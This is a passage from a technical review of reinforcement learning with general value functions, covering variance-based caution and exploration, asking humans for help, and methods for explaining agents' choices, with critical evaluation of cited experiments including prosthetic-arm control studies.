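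A designer who wants caution from the start can subtract a penalty for uncertain outcomes:

score = v − β√u

where v is the mean return of an action, u is its variance and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a shortcut has a mean return of 12 with a standard deviation of 8, and a longer route has a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. With β = 0, the robot takes the shortcut. With β = 0.5, the scores are 8 and 9.5, so it takes the longer route. The choice changes at β = 2/7, or about 0.29.

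If the cumulant already includes all the harm from an accident, the mean accounts for it, and it isn't obvious why the agent should also subtract a penalty. A penalty makes sense if the designer values reliability for its own sake or suspects that the cumulant leaves out some of the harm. It can also offset value estimates that are too high, which was its purpose in Özalp's STAC.

The penalty also lowers an action's score for returns that are better than expected. Suppose one action always returns 10 and another returns 10 or 30 with equal chance. The second has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so an agent with β above 1 rejects it, even though it never returns less than the first. If the aim is to avoid accidents, a prediction of the worst few per cent of returns would be a better guide.

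Özalp's 2026 experiments compared agents with and without the penalty and had mixed results. STAC also uses the penalty when learning values, so the experiments don't show how much of the penalty's effect came from more cautious decisions.

### When to explore and when to be careful

Low confidence can be a reason to try an action or to avoid it, depending on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a robot has 100 trips to make, and its usual route gives a reward of 10 per trip. A new route is equally likely to give 12 on every trip or 8 on every trip. The robot can try the new route once and then use the better route for the remaining trips.

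If the new route is good, the total is 100 × 12 = 1,200. If it is bad, the total is 8 + 99 × 10 = 998. The average is 1,099, more than the 1,000 from the usual route, so the robot should explore.

Suppose the bad route includes a staircase, and the one trip on which the robot discovers this returns −500. The total is then −500 + 990 = 490, and the average falls to 845, so the robot should keep to its usual route. Exploring and keeping to the usual route have the same average return when the bad trip returns −190. In a simulator, where a fall does no damage, the robot should try the new route in both cases.

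The number of remaining trips also matters. With only one trip left, the first version of the new route has an average return of 10, the same as the usual route, and the robot has no later trip on which to use what it learns.

This reasoning applies to epistemic uncertainty, which one trial removes in this example. If the new route returned 12 or 8 at random on every trip, trying it would not help the robot choose better next time. An exploration bonus should therefore depend mainly on epistemic uncertainty, but an agent designed to avoid accidents has reason to consider the randomness in outcomes as well.

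### Asking a person for help

If a mistake would be serious and a person is available, the agent can also ask for help. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) developed HULA, a method in which the agent asks for help when the variance of the return is high. During training, the agent learns the mean and the variance by the indirect method, without help. After training, it follows the expert's action if the variance in its current situation is above a threshold, and its own policy if the variance is below it. Lowering the threshold makes the agent ask more often.

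Singi and colleagues tested HULA in three simulated grid worlds. In two of them the floor was slippery, so the agent moved in its chosen direction only 45% of the time and otherwise in a random direction. One of these worlds had traps, and the other had a risky shortcut. In the third world, the agent saw only the 5-by-5 patch around it and could not tell some places apart. The expert never slipped and could see the whole map.

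The alternative was an agent that learned when to ask by calling the expert during training and paying a penalty for each call. In the slippery worlds, training one such agent took about 70,000 calls, compared with none for HULA. Once trained, the two agents compared as follows:

- In the trap world, they earned about the same for the same number of calls.
- In the shortcut world, the penalty-trained agent earned more. It had learned to head for the shortcut because it expected help there, while HULA had learned to avoid it.
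- In the world with limited vision, HULA earned more when it made between about three and eight calls, and the two did equally well with more.

HULA also did better than the same agent with no expert, but that comparison combines the benefit of help with the benefit of asking at the right time. Singi and colleagues did not test an agent that asked equally often at random moments. The experiments therefore show that an agent can use variance to decide when to ask for help, but not how much this improves on a simpler rule.

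Variance can also be low when help is most valuable. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the expert always succeeds. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) and help is worth 1 − p. When p is near 0, the variance is therefore near 0, while help is worth nearly 1.

| Agent's chance of success | Variance | Gain from help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
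| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent with a threshold of 0.1 asks only in the second case. It doesn't ask when it is certain to fail, even though help would be most useful then. A rule to ask whenever the predicted return is low would fix this. High variance can also come from randomness that the expert can't control. The expert's moves never slipped in the slippery worlds, but a real robot on ice would slip no matter who chose its actions.

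Variance also doesn't show whether the agent has seen the situation before. Singi and colleagues mention an earlier method, RCMP, in which the agent asks for help when several value estimates disagree, a sign of epistemic uncertainty. However, RCMP needs an expert during training.

### Choosing actions that improve many predictions

An agent can also use variance to decide what data to collect. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, the robot behaved at random while it learned about other policies. *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations* (Jain, Hanna and Precup, 2024) proposed GVFExplorer, which adjusts the behaviour policy so that all the GVFs become accurate sooner.

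The idea is to take more samples where returns vary more, because the standard error of an average is √(u/n). GVFExplorer sets the probability of each action to

b(a | s) = √(Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)² uᵢ(s, a)) / Z

where πᵢ is the target policy of the i-th GVF, uᵢ(s, a) is the variance of its return after action a, and Z is the sum of the square roots over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

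For example, a state might have two GVFs, one whose target policy always goes left, with a variance of 9, and one whose target policy always goes right, with a variance of 1. The square root for left is √(1² × 9 + 0) = 3, and for right it is √(0 + 1² × 1) = 1. The two square roots add up to 4, so the agent goes left 75% of the time and right 25% of the time.

The table shows why this is a good split. It gives the squared standard error of each estimate after 100 visits to the state, assuming each visit yields one independent return.

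| Split between left and right | Left estimate | Right estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50, as if the policies took turns | 9/50 = 0.18 | 1/50 = 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 75–25, GVFExplorer | 9/75 = 0.12 | 1/25 = 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 90–10, in proportion to the variance | 9/90 = 0.10 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0.20 |

GVFExplorer's split gives the lowest total. Without the square root, the agent would go left so often that it would gain nothing over an even split.

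The agent doesn't know the variances in advance, so it learns them with TD, recalculates its behaviour policy and repeats the process. Jain and colleagues' first theorem derives the formula, which ignores how a change in behaviour affects the variances of later steps. Their second theorem shows that no update increases the total variance over all the GVFs if the agent uses a table of states and exact variances. The variance of a single GVF can still rise, and the theorem doesn't establish how close the agent gets to the best possible behaviour.

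Jain and colleagues conclude that the total prediction error can't increase either. Their conclusion assumes unbiased estimates, but TD estimates are biased while the agent is still learning because they rely on other estimates that are not yet correct.

The theorems also require finite variances. Jain and colleagues show that the variances are finite if the average squared importance-sampling ratio is below 1/γ² in every state. This average is 1/0.75, or 1.33, for the policy that always goes left and 1/0.25, or 4, for the policy that always goes right. If every state were like this one, both policies would meet the condition only with γ below 0.5, but the grid experiments used γ = 0.99. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may violate the condition. Their practical algorithm avoids the problem by learning the variance without these ratios, but the variance it learns is not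 the one in the theorems.

### How well GVFExplorer works

The main tests used grids of 20 by 20 cells, where the agent moved at random 10% of the time. The GVFs predicted signals that appeared only at certain goal cells. The table shows the average squared error of the predictions after 2 million steps, or 4 million in the third test. "Taking turns" means following each target policy for one episode at a time. "Learning progress" rewards the agent for changes in its weights.

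| Test | Random actions | Taking turns | Learning progress | GVFExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies, same signal | 1.22 | 1.15 | 2.76 | 0.24 |
| Two policies, different signals | 0.54 | 0.47 | 4.1 | 0.04 |
| Four rooms, one signal drifting | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.78 | 0.46 |
| 40 GVFs | 2.66 | 2.35 | 53.3 | 1.66 |

Random actions and taking turns don't use certainty, so these tests compare behaviour with and without it. GVFExplorer had the lowest error every time, but its advantage may come partly from its step sizes. Jain and colleagues chose each method's final step size by its error after 800,000 steps, which gave 0.1 for GVFExplorer and 0.8 for taking turns in the second test.

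A larger step size leaves more noise in an estimate. If the targets are independent, the remaining variance is α/(2 − α) times the variance of the targets. This factor is 0.05 for α = 0.1 and 0.67 for α = 0.8, a 13-fold difference, and the errors in the table differ 12-fold. Better data may have allowed GVFExplorer to use a smaller step size, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the step size. A comparison at equal step sizes would be more convincing.

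GVFExplorer did not always do best. When the target policies already headed for the goals most of the time, following each of them in turn reached similar accuracy with fewer samples. When the features merged every four cells into one, choosing actions at random gave the lowest error, because GVFExplorer's variance estimates had become too inaccurate.

Jain and colleagues also tested GVFExplorer on two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah", with five runs each. Its prediction error fell faster than when the agent acted randomly or took turns among the policies. None of the tests measured reward, so they show that variance can help an agent collect data, but not that the agent then makes better decisions. The method also needs a second network to estimate the variances. Jain and colleagues warn that signals with much larger values than the rest could take up too much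 of the agent's time.

### Learning progress as a reward

Another way to guide exploration is to reward the agent for learning. The reward can be the total change in the agent's weights at each step. The agent then gets more reward in situations where its predictions are still improving than in those it already predicts well.

Noise can make this method reward an agent that is no longer learning. Suppose one state always returns 1, and the agent's estimate starts at 0 with α = 0.1. The first visit changes the estimate by 0.1 and the fiftieth by less than 0.001, so the reward disappears as it should. In another state, the return is +1 or −1 at random. Even after the estimate reaches the correct value of 0, each return moves it by about 0.1, so the agent keeps receiving a reward. Step sizes that shrink when errors cancel, as in TIDBD, would reduce this false reward.

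In 2020, Linke and colleagues studied rewards of this kind in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*. Jain and colleagues point out that this study used a setting without states, which avoids the difficulties of off-policy learning and function approximation. McLeod and colleagues later used weight changes as a reward in full environments, and the learning-progress column in the table is based on their method.

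That column does not fairly represent learning progress in general, because Jain and colleagues replaced the original method's learning algorithm with a simpler one. They also attribute the poor result with 40 GVFs to the different sizes of the signals, since predicting larger numbers tends to produce larger weight changes. Scaling the signals to the same range might help.

The 2025 Atari experiments of Carrasco-Davis and colleagues are cleaner evidence that it helps to give noise less weight. But they used this signal to choose which past experience the agent replayed, not which actions it tried, so they only indirectly support using it to guide exploration.

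## Explaining an agent's choices through its predictions

An agent that bases its actions on predictions could also offer those predictions as its reasons. For example, a robot that turned away from a doorway might report that it expected to bump into something if it drove through. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* makes a case for using GVFs this way:

- The question functions show what a prediction is about.
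- If the prediction is a weighted sum of the agent's inputs, the weights show how the agent arrived at it.
- An agent should assess its own predictions before it explains its decisions to anyone else.

Because the paper is a perspective piece without experiments, the case depends on how well each of these claims holds up.

### Reading the question

The obstacle prediction is easy to interpret because an engineer defined its GVF using a sensor and an event that people already understand. Anyone who sees the cumulant and discount can work out, without looking at the weights, that it predicts the number of steps to an obstacle.

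Many GVFs in this research are much harder to interpret. Most of the wall-following robot's predictions were about randomly chosen internal features. A prediction about a single bit of the prosthetic arm's sensor data is exactly defined but would mean nothing to the person wearing the arm. When an agent discovers its own questions, a neural network produces the cumulants, and even the agent's designer may not know what they measure.

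This is a problem for the larger proposal. Predictive knowledge should scale because an agent can add new predictions without human help, but people can understand a prediction most easily when a person chose the question it answers.

### Reading the weights

Suppose a robot predicts its motor current as 0.5 × speed + 2 × slope. At a speed of 4 on a slope of 1, the prediction is 2 + 2 = 4. This sum fully explains how the robot arrived at its prediction, and it shows that half of the predicted current comes from the slope.

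The weights behind a prediction don't necessarily describe the world well. If the robot has two speed sensors that always agree, weights of 0.5 and 0 give the same prediction as weights of 1.5 and −1. From the second pair, a reader could wrongly conclude that a higher reading on the second sensor lowers the current.

The larger difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that most agents first turn their inputs into features and apply the weights to those. With tile coding, a person can still trace a weight back to a range of readings from one or two sensors. But if every feature depends on all the sensors, as in the TIDBD experiments, a large weight doesn't identify any particular sensor. Features from a neural network are usually even harder to interpret.

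An alternative that works for any model is to change an input and see how the prediction changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) applies this test to an agent whose observations include an inventory of tools, such as swords, and materials, such as wood. Changing the inventory greatly affected the predicted value, which suggests that the agent had learned to use the inventory to measure its progress.

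The test shows what influences a prediction, which may differ from what influences a choice. For example, if an extra sword raises the values of attacking and retreating by 3 each, it has a large effect on both predictions but doesn't change which action has the higher value.

The paper also claims that people can interpret each GVF independently because the agent learns each one separately, but this doesn't hold when GVFs depend on each other. In the Minecraft experiment, the touch-left GVF's question was easy to read, but a person also had to examine the touch GVF to understand the touch-left GVF's mistakes.

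### Explaining to itself and to others

The paper distinguishes between *introspective explanation*, in which an agent evaluates its own signals and decisions, and *exteroceptive explanation*, in which it communicates them to others. The paper argues that introspective explanation comes first because an agent has to commit to a decision before it can justify it. The agent therefore needs to use signals such as variance, surprise and learned step sizes to judge whether its predictions are reliable enough to act on.

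An agent has to make a decision before it can explain it, but it doesn't have to assess its predictions. The controller that made cats walk never rated its predictions, yet an engineer could explain each step exactly by checking which prediction or sensor reading had crossed its threshold. Self-assessment does improve an explanation, because a person should know whether the prediction behind a decision came from the first step of learning or the ten-thousandth.

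Self-assessment is also an explanation only in a loose sense, because a signal such as surprise doesn't identify the cause, which the robot's operator needs to know.

The paper also describes fixed responses as inherently explainable because they are deterministic, but explaining one requires access to the rule and its input signals. The cat controller, for example, could move the leg to the same next phase because of either a prediction or a raw sensor reading. Even though the rule was fixed, someone who saw only the leg couldn't tell which had caused the movement.

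Researchers on self-driving cars have had mixed views of GVFs as explanations. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) recommended further work on GVFs, but called their explanatory value undetermined because GVFs commit an agent to a particular way of encoding knowledge. A longer survey from the same group, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), was more favourable. It cited the perspective piece and concluded that GVFs deserve more attention as a basis for explanation. The perspective piece had added an argument but no test, so it did little to settle the question.

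### What will follow and what caused the choice

An explanation of an agent's choice is *faithful* if it describes how the agent actually made that choice. An explanation that cites a prediction can be unfaithful even if the prediction is accurate, readable and reliable, because the prediction may have played no part in the choice. Suppose a robot always turns left at a junction because its programmer told it to, while a GVF running alongside correctly predicts that turning right would use more power. "I turned left to save power" would then be a false explanation, because the robot did not use the prediction to choose.

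*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes a related distinction between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. In its example, an agent navigates using signs that show directions and distances, but it follows the directions and ignores the distances. An observer can use the distances to predict how well the agent will do, so they help to explain the prediction but not the behaviour. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how much each feature of the state contributes to each of these three.

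GVFs can explain an agent's choice only if the agent uses them to make it. One way to guarantee this is to build the agent so that its action values depend only on its GVFs.

### Embedded self-prediction

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built such an agent. For each action, it first predicts a set of outcomes that a person has named, such as a safe landing or the amount of fuel used. A *combining function*, f, then turns these predictions into the value of the action:

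q(s, a) = f(v₁(s, a), v₂(s, a), …, vₙ(s, a))

Here each v is a GVF, and q is the expected reward. The agent picks the action with the highest q. The target policy of every GVF is the agent's own policy, so the agent predicts what will happen if it takes action a and then follows that policy. Lin and colleagues therefore call the design *embedded self-prediction* (ESP).

In the simplest case, f is a weighted sum. Suppose a robot predicts its chance of reaching a goal and its chance of a collision, and computes

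q = 10 × goal − 5 × collision

| | Goal | Collision | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Action B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 |
| Contribution to A's lead | +2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The robot prefers A because the better chance of reaching the goal outweighs the higher risk of a collision. The comparison is *contrastive*, meaning that it explains why the robot chose A rather than B. It also shows that raising the penalty for each collision from 5 to more than about 6.7 would make the robot choose B. Someone who thinks the robot takes too many risks can therefore question whether that penalty is high enough.

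Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if the contributions add up to the difference in value between the two actions. This one is sound, since 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5.

The agent has to learn its predictions and its policy together, because the GVFs predict what the current policy will lead to and the policy depends on the GVFs. Lin and colleagues used one neural network for the GVFs and another for f. The GVF network learns from the named outcomes, the network for f learns from the reward, and both compute their targets with slowly changing copies. Their proof of convergence to the best policy covers only a version that uses tables instead of neural networks, and it assumes that the predictions carry enough information and that the copies change rarely enough.

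The GVF network stays fixed while f learns from the reward, which helps keep the explanations faithful. Otherwise, training on the reward might gradually change the output labelled "collision" to represent something else that helps the agent score.

### Combining functions that are not sums

A weighted sum may be too simple to represent a good policy. If f is a neural network, the effect of one prediction can depend on the others, so there is no single weight to report for it.

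Lin and colleagues handle this with *integrated gradients*, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. The method follows a straight line from the predictions for the less preferred action to those for the preferred one, and averages how sensitive f is to each prediction along that line. A prediction's contribution is this average multiplied by the difference in that prediction between the two actions.

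For example, suppose reaching the goal counts only if the robot avoids a collision:

q = 10 × goal × (1 − collision)

The value of A is now 10 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 5.4, and the value of B is 10 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 6.3, so the robot prefers B by 0.9. The response to the goal prediction is 10 × (1 − collision), which is 6 at A and 9 at B and averages 7.5 along the line from A to B. The goal prediction falls by 0.2, so it contributes −1.5. The response to the collision prediction averages −8, and that prediction falls by 0.3, so it contributes +2.4. The contributions total 0.9, which matches the difference in value. Using only the responses at A would have given contributions of −1.2 and +2.7, which total 1.5.

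Attributing the whole 0.9 to collisions and nothing to the goal would also be sound, since the parts still add up, even though the robot clearly responds to both. Integrated gradients avoid this arbitrary split, but their result still depends on choosing a straight line between the two actions.

An agent with dozens of predictions produces too many contributions for a person to take in. Lin and colleagues therefore show a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. If the contributions are +5, +3, +1 and −6, the explanation consists of +5 and +3, because +5 alone does not outweigh −6 but their sum, +8, does.

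A short explanation can leave out what a person most wants to know. In the example with the weighted sum, the goal's +2.0 outweighs the −1.5 from collisions, so the minimal explanation for choosing A is that A is more likely to reach the goal. It omits that A is also four times as likely to cause a collision. The explanation accounts for the agent's preference, but a person would also need to know the collision risk to judge whether that preference is acceptable.

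### What the ESP experiments found

Lin and colleagues tested ESP on three tasks, training each agent ten times. In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft using three engines. In Cart Pole, it balances a pole on a moving cart. In Tug of War, a strategy game the researchers built in StarCraft II, two players buy units to attack each other's bases along two lanes.

Making the agents explainable did not reduce their performance. On Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, ESP agents ended up performing about as well as standard agents that learn action values directly. In Tug of War, an ESP agent with 17 predictions won nearly all its games against the opponent it had trained on. A network of the same shape that didn't learn the named predictions consistently failed to learn the game, probably because all its information had to pass through 17 unlabelled numbers.

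The researchers also simulated what the agents went on to do and compared it with the GVF predictions. The average error was small by the end of training in all three tasks. This test matters because an explanation that cites landing or damage is misleading if the prediction has little to do with what actually happens.

Some explanations revealed flaws in what the agent had learned. In one Cart Pole state, the cart was moving towards the right end of its track, and the agent pushed it left. The explanation correctly gave the edge as the main reason. Lin and colleagues then mirrored the state, so the cart was moving towards the left end. The agent pushed left again, towards the edge, and the explanation cited the angle of the pole. The researchers concluded that the agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was, presumably because it had rarely been there during training.

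In Tug of War, an ESP agent met an unfamiliar opponent who was attacking in force along the bottom lane. The agent could have afforded a defence but bought only one building for that lane and lost the game. According to the explanation, the agent predicted that a larger purchase would protect the bottom lane, but it gave more weight to the damage its own units would do later in the top lane. The researchers found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training.

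In this case, the explanation was sound but the decision was bad. Such explanations are useful for finding faults, since one that made the decision look sensible would have hidden the problem. However, Lin and colleagues selected these examples and left user studies for future work, so the experiments don't show how often someone who doesn't already suspect a flaw would find one.

### When the outcomes arrive

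A GVF adds up outcomes over time, so it conceals when they happen. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot can choose between two actions with these expected rewards:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Second action | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |

The agent is indifferent between the actions, but a person who may have to switch the robot off after two steps should prefer the first.

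*Temporal Policy Decomposition* (TPD), which Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, recovers the timing. It splits a GVF into the expected outcome at each future step:

q(s, a) = O₁ + γO₂ + γ²O₃ + …

where O₁ is the expected cumulant on the next step, O₂ on the one after it, and so on. If the cumulant is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, each O is simply the probability of the event at that step.

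To learn these numbers, the agent learns a separate total for each horizon. The total over h steps, q_h, has the target

c + γq_{h−1}(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′, and q₀ is 0. Subtracting neighbouring totals gives the individual steps. For the second action, the total over two steps is 0 and the total over three steps is 8.1, so O₃ = 8.1/0.81 = 10. Learning is off-policy, which makes it possible to explain actions that the policy would not choose.

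The explanation can cover only a finite number of steps, H. If each outcome lies between −1 and 1, the discounted sum of the outcomes it leaves out is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) in magnitude. With γ = 0.9 and H = 30, that is about 0.42, compared with a maximum total of 10.

### A taxi that may run out of fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues tried TPD on a simulated taxi that had to pick up and drop off a passenger. Each attempt to move used one unit of fuel, and traffic blocked 10% of attempts. The reward was 10 for the pickup, 20 for the drop-off and -100 for running out of fuel. The researchers first trained a near-optimal policy, then learned the probabilities of events such as pickup, refuelling and failure under that policy.

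In one comparison, the two starting states differed by a single unit of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger after four or five steps and drop them off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it was likely to refuel first and reach the passenger after about 18 steps. A single value for each state would not have shown this change of plan.

Another comparison explained why the taxi went south rather than east. The expected penalty for running out of fuel was similar in both directions, but going east took longer and included a stop to refuel. The forecast for going south would have made the choice seem reckless by itself, because it gave the taxi a roughly even chance of running out of fuel.

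The team calculated the correct probabilities and compared them with the predictions over states from 10,000 episodes. The mean squared errors correspond to typical errors of 0.002 to 0.024, so most predictions were very close. The largest errors for actions that the policy chose were much bigger, averaging 0.12 to 0.28 over ten runs, depending on the event. For actions it didn't choose, the largest errors reached 0.44 for a drop-off and 0.78 for a move.

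Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. That seems right on average, but a low average error is easier to achieve because an event such as a drop-off has a probability near zero at most steps. The large errors for rejected actions matter because contrastive explanations also depend on those predictions. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest adding confidence intervals in future work, which would help a person recognise an unreliable comparison.

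Separate probabilities also don't show which outcomes happen together. A reward probability of 0.5 at step 4 and 0.5 at step 5 could mean that the agent always gets one reward, at either step, or that it gets two rewards half the time and none the other half.

### Splitting the reward estimate itself

TPD learns its predictions alongside a finished policy, which never uses them. *Temporal Reward Decomposition* (TRD) builds the timing of rewards into the estimate that the agent uses to choose actions. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) changes the output of an agent's value network from one number per action to one list per action. Each list contains the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps, followed by one entry for all later rewards. The agent adds up each list and picks the action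 with the highest total.

In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the lists are

- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The totals are 3.26 and 3.52, so the drone flies down. The lists show that the points are equal and that the drone prefers the coins only because they arrive sooner.

The agent learns each entry in the list from the previous entry in the next state's list, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away in the next state. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that learning the outcome at each step directly would require stretches of experience in which the agent follows the target policy. Bootstrapping from the next state's list removes that requirement.

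Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games rather than starting from scratch. With 25 separate steps, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals: 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. Training ran about 10% slower. However, the explanations describe the retrained agents and may not apply where the originals would have acted differently.

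The predictions made sense. In Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot. In Breakout, the area around the ball most influenced the prediction of the next reward, while predictions of rewards 40 steps ahead depended more on the remaining bricks. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent predicted that firing immediately would bring a reward slightly sooner than waiting, but would make no difference afterwards.

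Because rewards in these games were 0 or 1 per step, Towers and colleagues interpret the expected reward as the agent's confidence that it will receive a reward. This confidence is about a random outcome and doesn't show how much experience the estimate is based on.

### Testing for faithfulness

These methods support different claims, depending on whether the agent's choice uses the predictions.

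| Method | Does the choice depend on the predictions? | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| ESP | Yes, through the combining function | Which predicted outcomes made one action preferable |
| TRD | Yes, through their sum | When the rewards behind an action's value should arrive |
| TPD | No | What is likely to follow an action, and when |
| Changing an input | Not necessarily | Which inputs influence a prediction |

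Changing a prediction and seeing whether the choice changes is a direct test of whether the prediction affects the choice. In the weighted-sum example, raising A's collision prediction from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers A's value from 7 to 6, so the robot switches to B. With TRD, changing a predicted reward can change the total and therefore the choice. But moving a reward from one entry to another without changing its discounted size has no effect, so timing affects the choice only through the discount. Changing a TPD prediction never changes what the taxi does.

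An ESP agent passes this test by design. We still need evidence that its predictions match their labels, and the comparison with simulated futures provides good evidence of that in Lin and colleagues' three tasks. Even a fully faithful ESP explanation, though, doesn't explain the predictions themselves. It can show that the robot rejected an action because it predicted a collision, but the neural network that made the prediction is as hard to interpret as any other.

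### Do explanations help people understand an agent?

A faithful explanation may still be useless to its reader. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations helped people understand an agent. They used a special case of ESP in which each GVF predicts one part of the reward and f adds the predictions. The 124 participants, none of them AI experts, watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group then saw bars showing the agent's predictions for six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts. A second group saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the predictions. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

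Afterwards the participants described how the agent made its decisions. Only those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the control group. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars did significantly better than those who had not. Participants' success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely between decisions, and no group showed signs of improving over time.

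The bars showed that the agent wrongly expected large penalties for damaging friendly units, even for actions that attacked an enemy. It had learned these values while making random exploratory moves, so they included mistakes that it no longer made. Eight participants noticed the problem, and all of them had seen the bars. This is some evidence that readable predictions can help non-experts find errors, although most participants missed this one.

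Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) later tested TRD in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people a screen from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

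| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% |
| TRD summary of the next 40 expected rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% |

Much of the TRD result comes from one goal, losing a life. Participants recognised the agent with that goal 50.5% of the time, probably because only that agent expected negative rewards. Their accuracy averaged about 30% for the other three goals. Participants were generally overconfident, and with TRD their confidence didn't predict whether they were right. Their sense of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy for any of the methods, so asking users whether an explanation makes sense is a poor way to evaluate it.

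The TRD summaries didn't label the rewards, so participants had to infer the agent's goal from the rewards' size and timing. A GVF that predicted the number of dots or ghosts eaten would have made the task much easier. The study is evidence that reward timing alone explains little to most people, but it didn't test predictions about outcomes they can recognise.

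## Showing an agent's predictions to the people who work with it

A person who shares control of a robotic arm with a learning agent has to respond to its predictions as they change, many times a second. They don't have time to study an explanation of the agent's last move, as someone watching a game does. A vibration or a sound can convey a prediction quickly enough.

*Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* claims that people working with such systems consistently said they did not trust them when they could not see their predictions, and that people performed better once they could perceive the predictions. These claims need separate evidence, because a person can do better with a device without trusting it. The paper relies most on two robotic-arm experiments that tested visible predictions, one with a single participant and the other with five.

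### Choosing the next joint of a prosthetic arm

A powered prosthetic arm usually has more joints than its user has muscle signals to control them. Commonly, the user tenses one muscle to step through a fixed list of joints, then moves the selected joint with other muscles. Drinking a cup of coffee takes several switches, from the hand to the elbow and back.

Edwards, Dawson and colleagues (2016), in *Application of real-time machine learning to myoelectric prosthesis control*, had a robotic arm reorder its list of joints as it learned. One GVF per joint predicted how much the user would move that joint over about the next 1.7 seconds. When the user asked to switch joints, the arm selected the one with the highest prediction first. A synthesised voice named the selected joint, but the user had no access to the predictions behind the choice.

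In the first experiment, one person with an amputation and one without repeated a simple sequence of movements for three minutes at a time. Reordering the list saved each of them about 20 seconds per trial. In the second, three people without amputations moved five balls from one side of a box to the other, five times per trial. *Adaptive and Autonomous Switching* (Edwards, 2016), a thesis that includes this study, gives the averages over three trials with each list.

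| Participant | Switches, fixed list | Switches, reordered list | Minutes switching, fixed list | Minutes switching, reordered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (experienced) | 463 | 337 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 2 (new to such arms) | 528 | 359 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| 3 (new to such arms) | 503 | 369 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

All three participants needed between 27% and 32% fewer switches, but only the experienced user clearly saved time. Participant 2's times with the fixed list varied by more than the apparent saving, and participant 3 saved no time. Edwards and colleagues report a significant decrease in switching time for both tasks, but that claim seems too strong for the two newcomers.

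The newcomers tended to hesitate after a switch before they moved the joint. One participant said he paused to check whether the arm had chosen correctly, while the experienced user reported more trust in its choices. This is evidence of distrust, but it doesn't show that hidden predictions caused it. A user can memorise that the elbow is two steps away on a fixed list, but has to check a list that keeps changing, even if the arm is usually right. The study didn't test a version with visible predictions, so there is nothing to compare the hesitation with.

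### Warning the user before an automatic switch

Even a perfectly ordered list requires one switch for every change of joint. Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski (2016), in *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch*, let the arm make some of these switches itself. The GVF's question is whether the user would accept a switch if the arm made one now:

- The cumulant is 1 if the user finishes switching by moving a different joint, and 0 if the user goes back to the old one.
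- The discount is 1 while switching continues and 0 once the user moves a joint.

The correct value is therefore the probability that the user would accept the switch. The arm switched when its prediction exceeded 0.3, but only if it was at rest and the user had not already started to switch. If the user switched back, the prediction fell. With one experienced operator, the arm learned to switch after four visits to the same position. When the researchers changed the task, three corrections stopped the arm from making a switch that the operator no longer wanted.

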